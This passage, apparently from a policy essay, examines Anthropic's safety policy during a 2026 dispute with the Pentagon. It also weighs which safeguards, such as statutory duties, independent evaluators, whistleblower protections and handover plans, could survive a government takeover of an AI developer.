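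The details mostly support the company's account. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute did not involve a promise to pause training. Anthropic could hardly have rewritten its entire policy in response to an ultimatum it received the same day, although the wider dispute had begun the previous autumn. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that two days after the ultimatum, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand.

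The old policy was also about to become more demanding. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's change log that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research. In May 2025, months before the dispute, the company had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The Pentagon may have had some influence, but there is no good evidence that it did.

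Anthropic added some checks in April 2026. It gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

### Provisions that could survive a transfer

Most of a developer's safety rules are voluntary, so a new owner could cancel them. Four kinds of provision might last longer.

Statutory duties would bind a new owner as well as the old one if Congress wrote them that way. Company safety policies have already served as a model for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to Williams and Freund. But states generally can't regulate federal operations without permission from Congress, so California's law might not apply to a federally run lab. A federal statute would have to cover government projects explicitly. The Center for AI Safety reports that the draft Great American AI Act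 would require independent audits of leading developers but would also override local laws on AI development.

The weaker compliance of public power plants and water utilities suggests that a legal duty alone is not enough. A government lab would also need an enforcer independent of the officials running it.

**Independent evaluators** have somewhat better evidence behind them, since longer licence reviews correlate with fewer safety events at nuclear reactors. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a reasonable starting point. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, they see almost everything, and they can publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organizations do this work. For it to survive a takeover, the reviewers would need security clearances in advance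 and funding that the new owner could not cut off.

**Protection for staff who report problems** is easy to justify but largely untested in AI. Anthropic bans retaliation and does not let non-disparagement agreements stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A new board could drop both rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a channel that must resolve each complaint, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can stay anonymous. It also recommends extending whistleblower law to staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

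For emergencies, it suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. That is good evidence that a dedicated channel can carry a warning faster, but we can learn little from it about whether employees would dare to send a warning or a president would act on one.

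Written handover plans could prevent some of the damage from a sudden transfer. A plan could name the people who must stay, list the known flaws in each model, and forbid changes to safeguards for six months without an outside review. The latest Risk Report would be a useful baseline because it describes the safeguards in place. Anthropic already promises to report significant departures from them, and the new owner could take on that promise. Belfield's proposal to start a public-private partnership with a pilot project could help in a similar way, because it would expose problems before the government absorbed every other project.

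The evidence for handover plans is indirect and comes mainly from the accidents that followed the mass dismissals at Venezuela's oil company. No one has tested such a plan at an AI developer, and the companies have a reason not to write one, because it would make them easier to seize. Congress could require one anyway, as it already requires the largest American banks to plan for their own failure.
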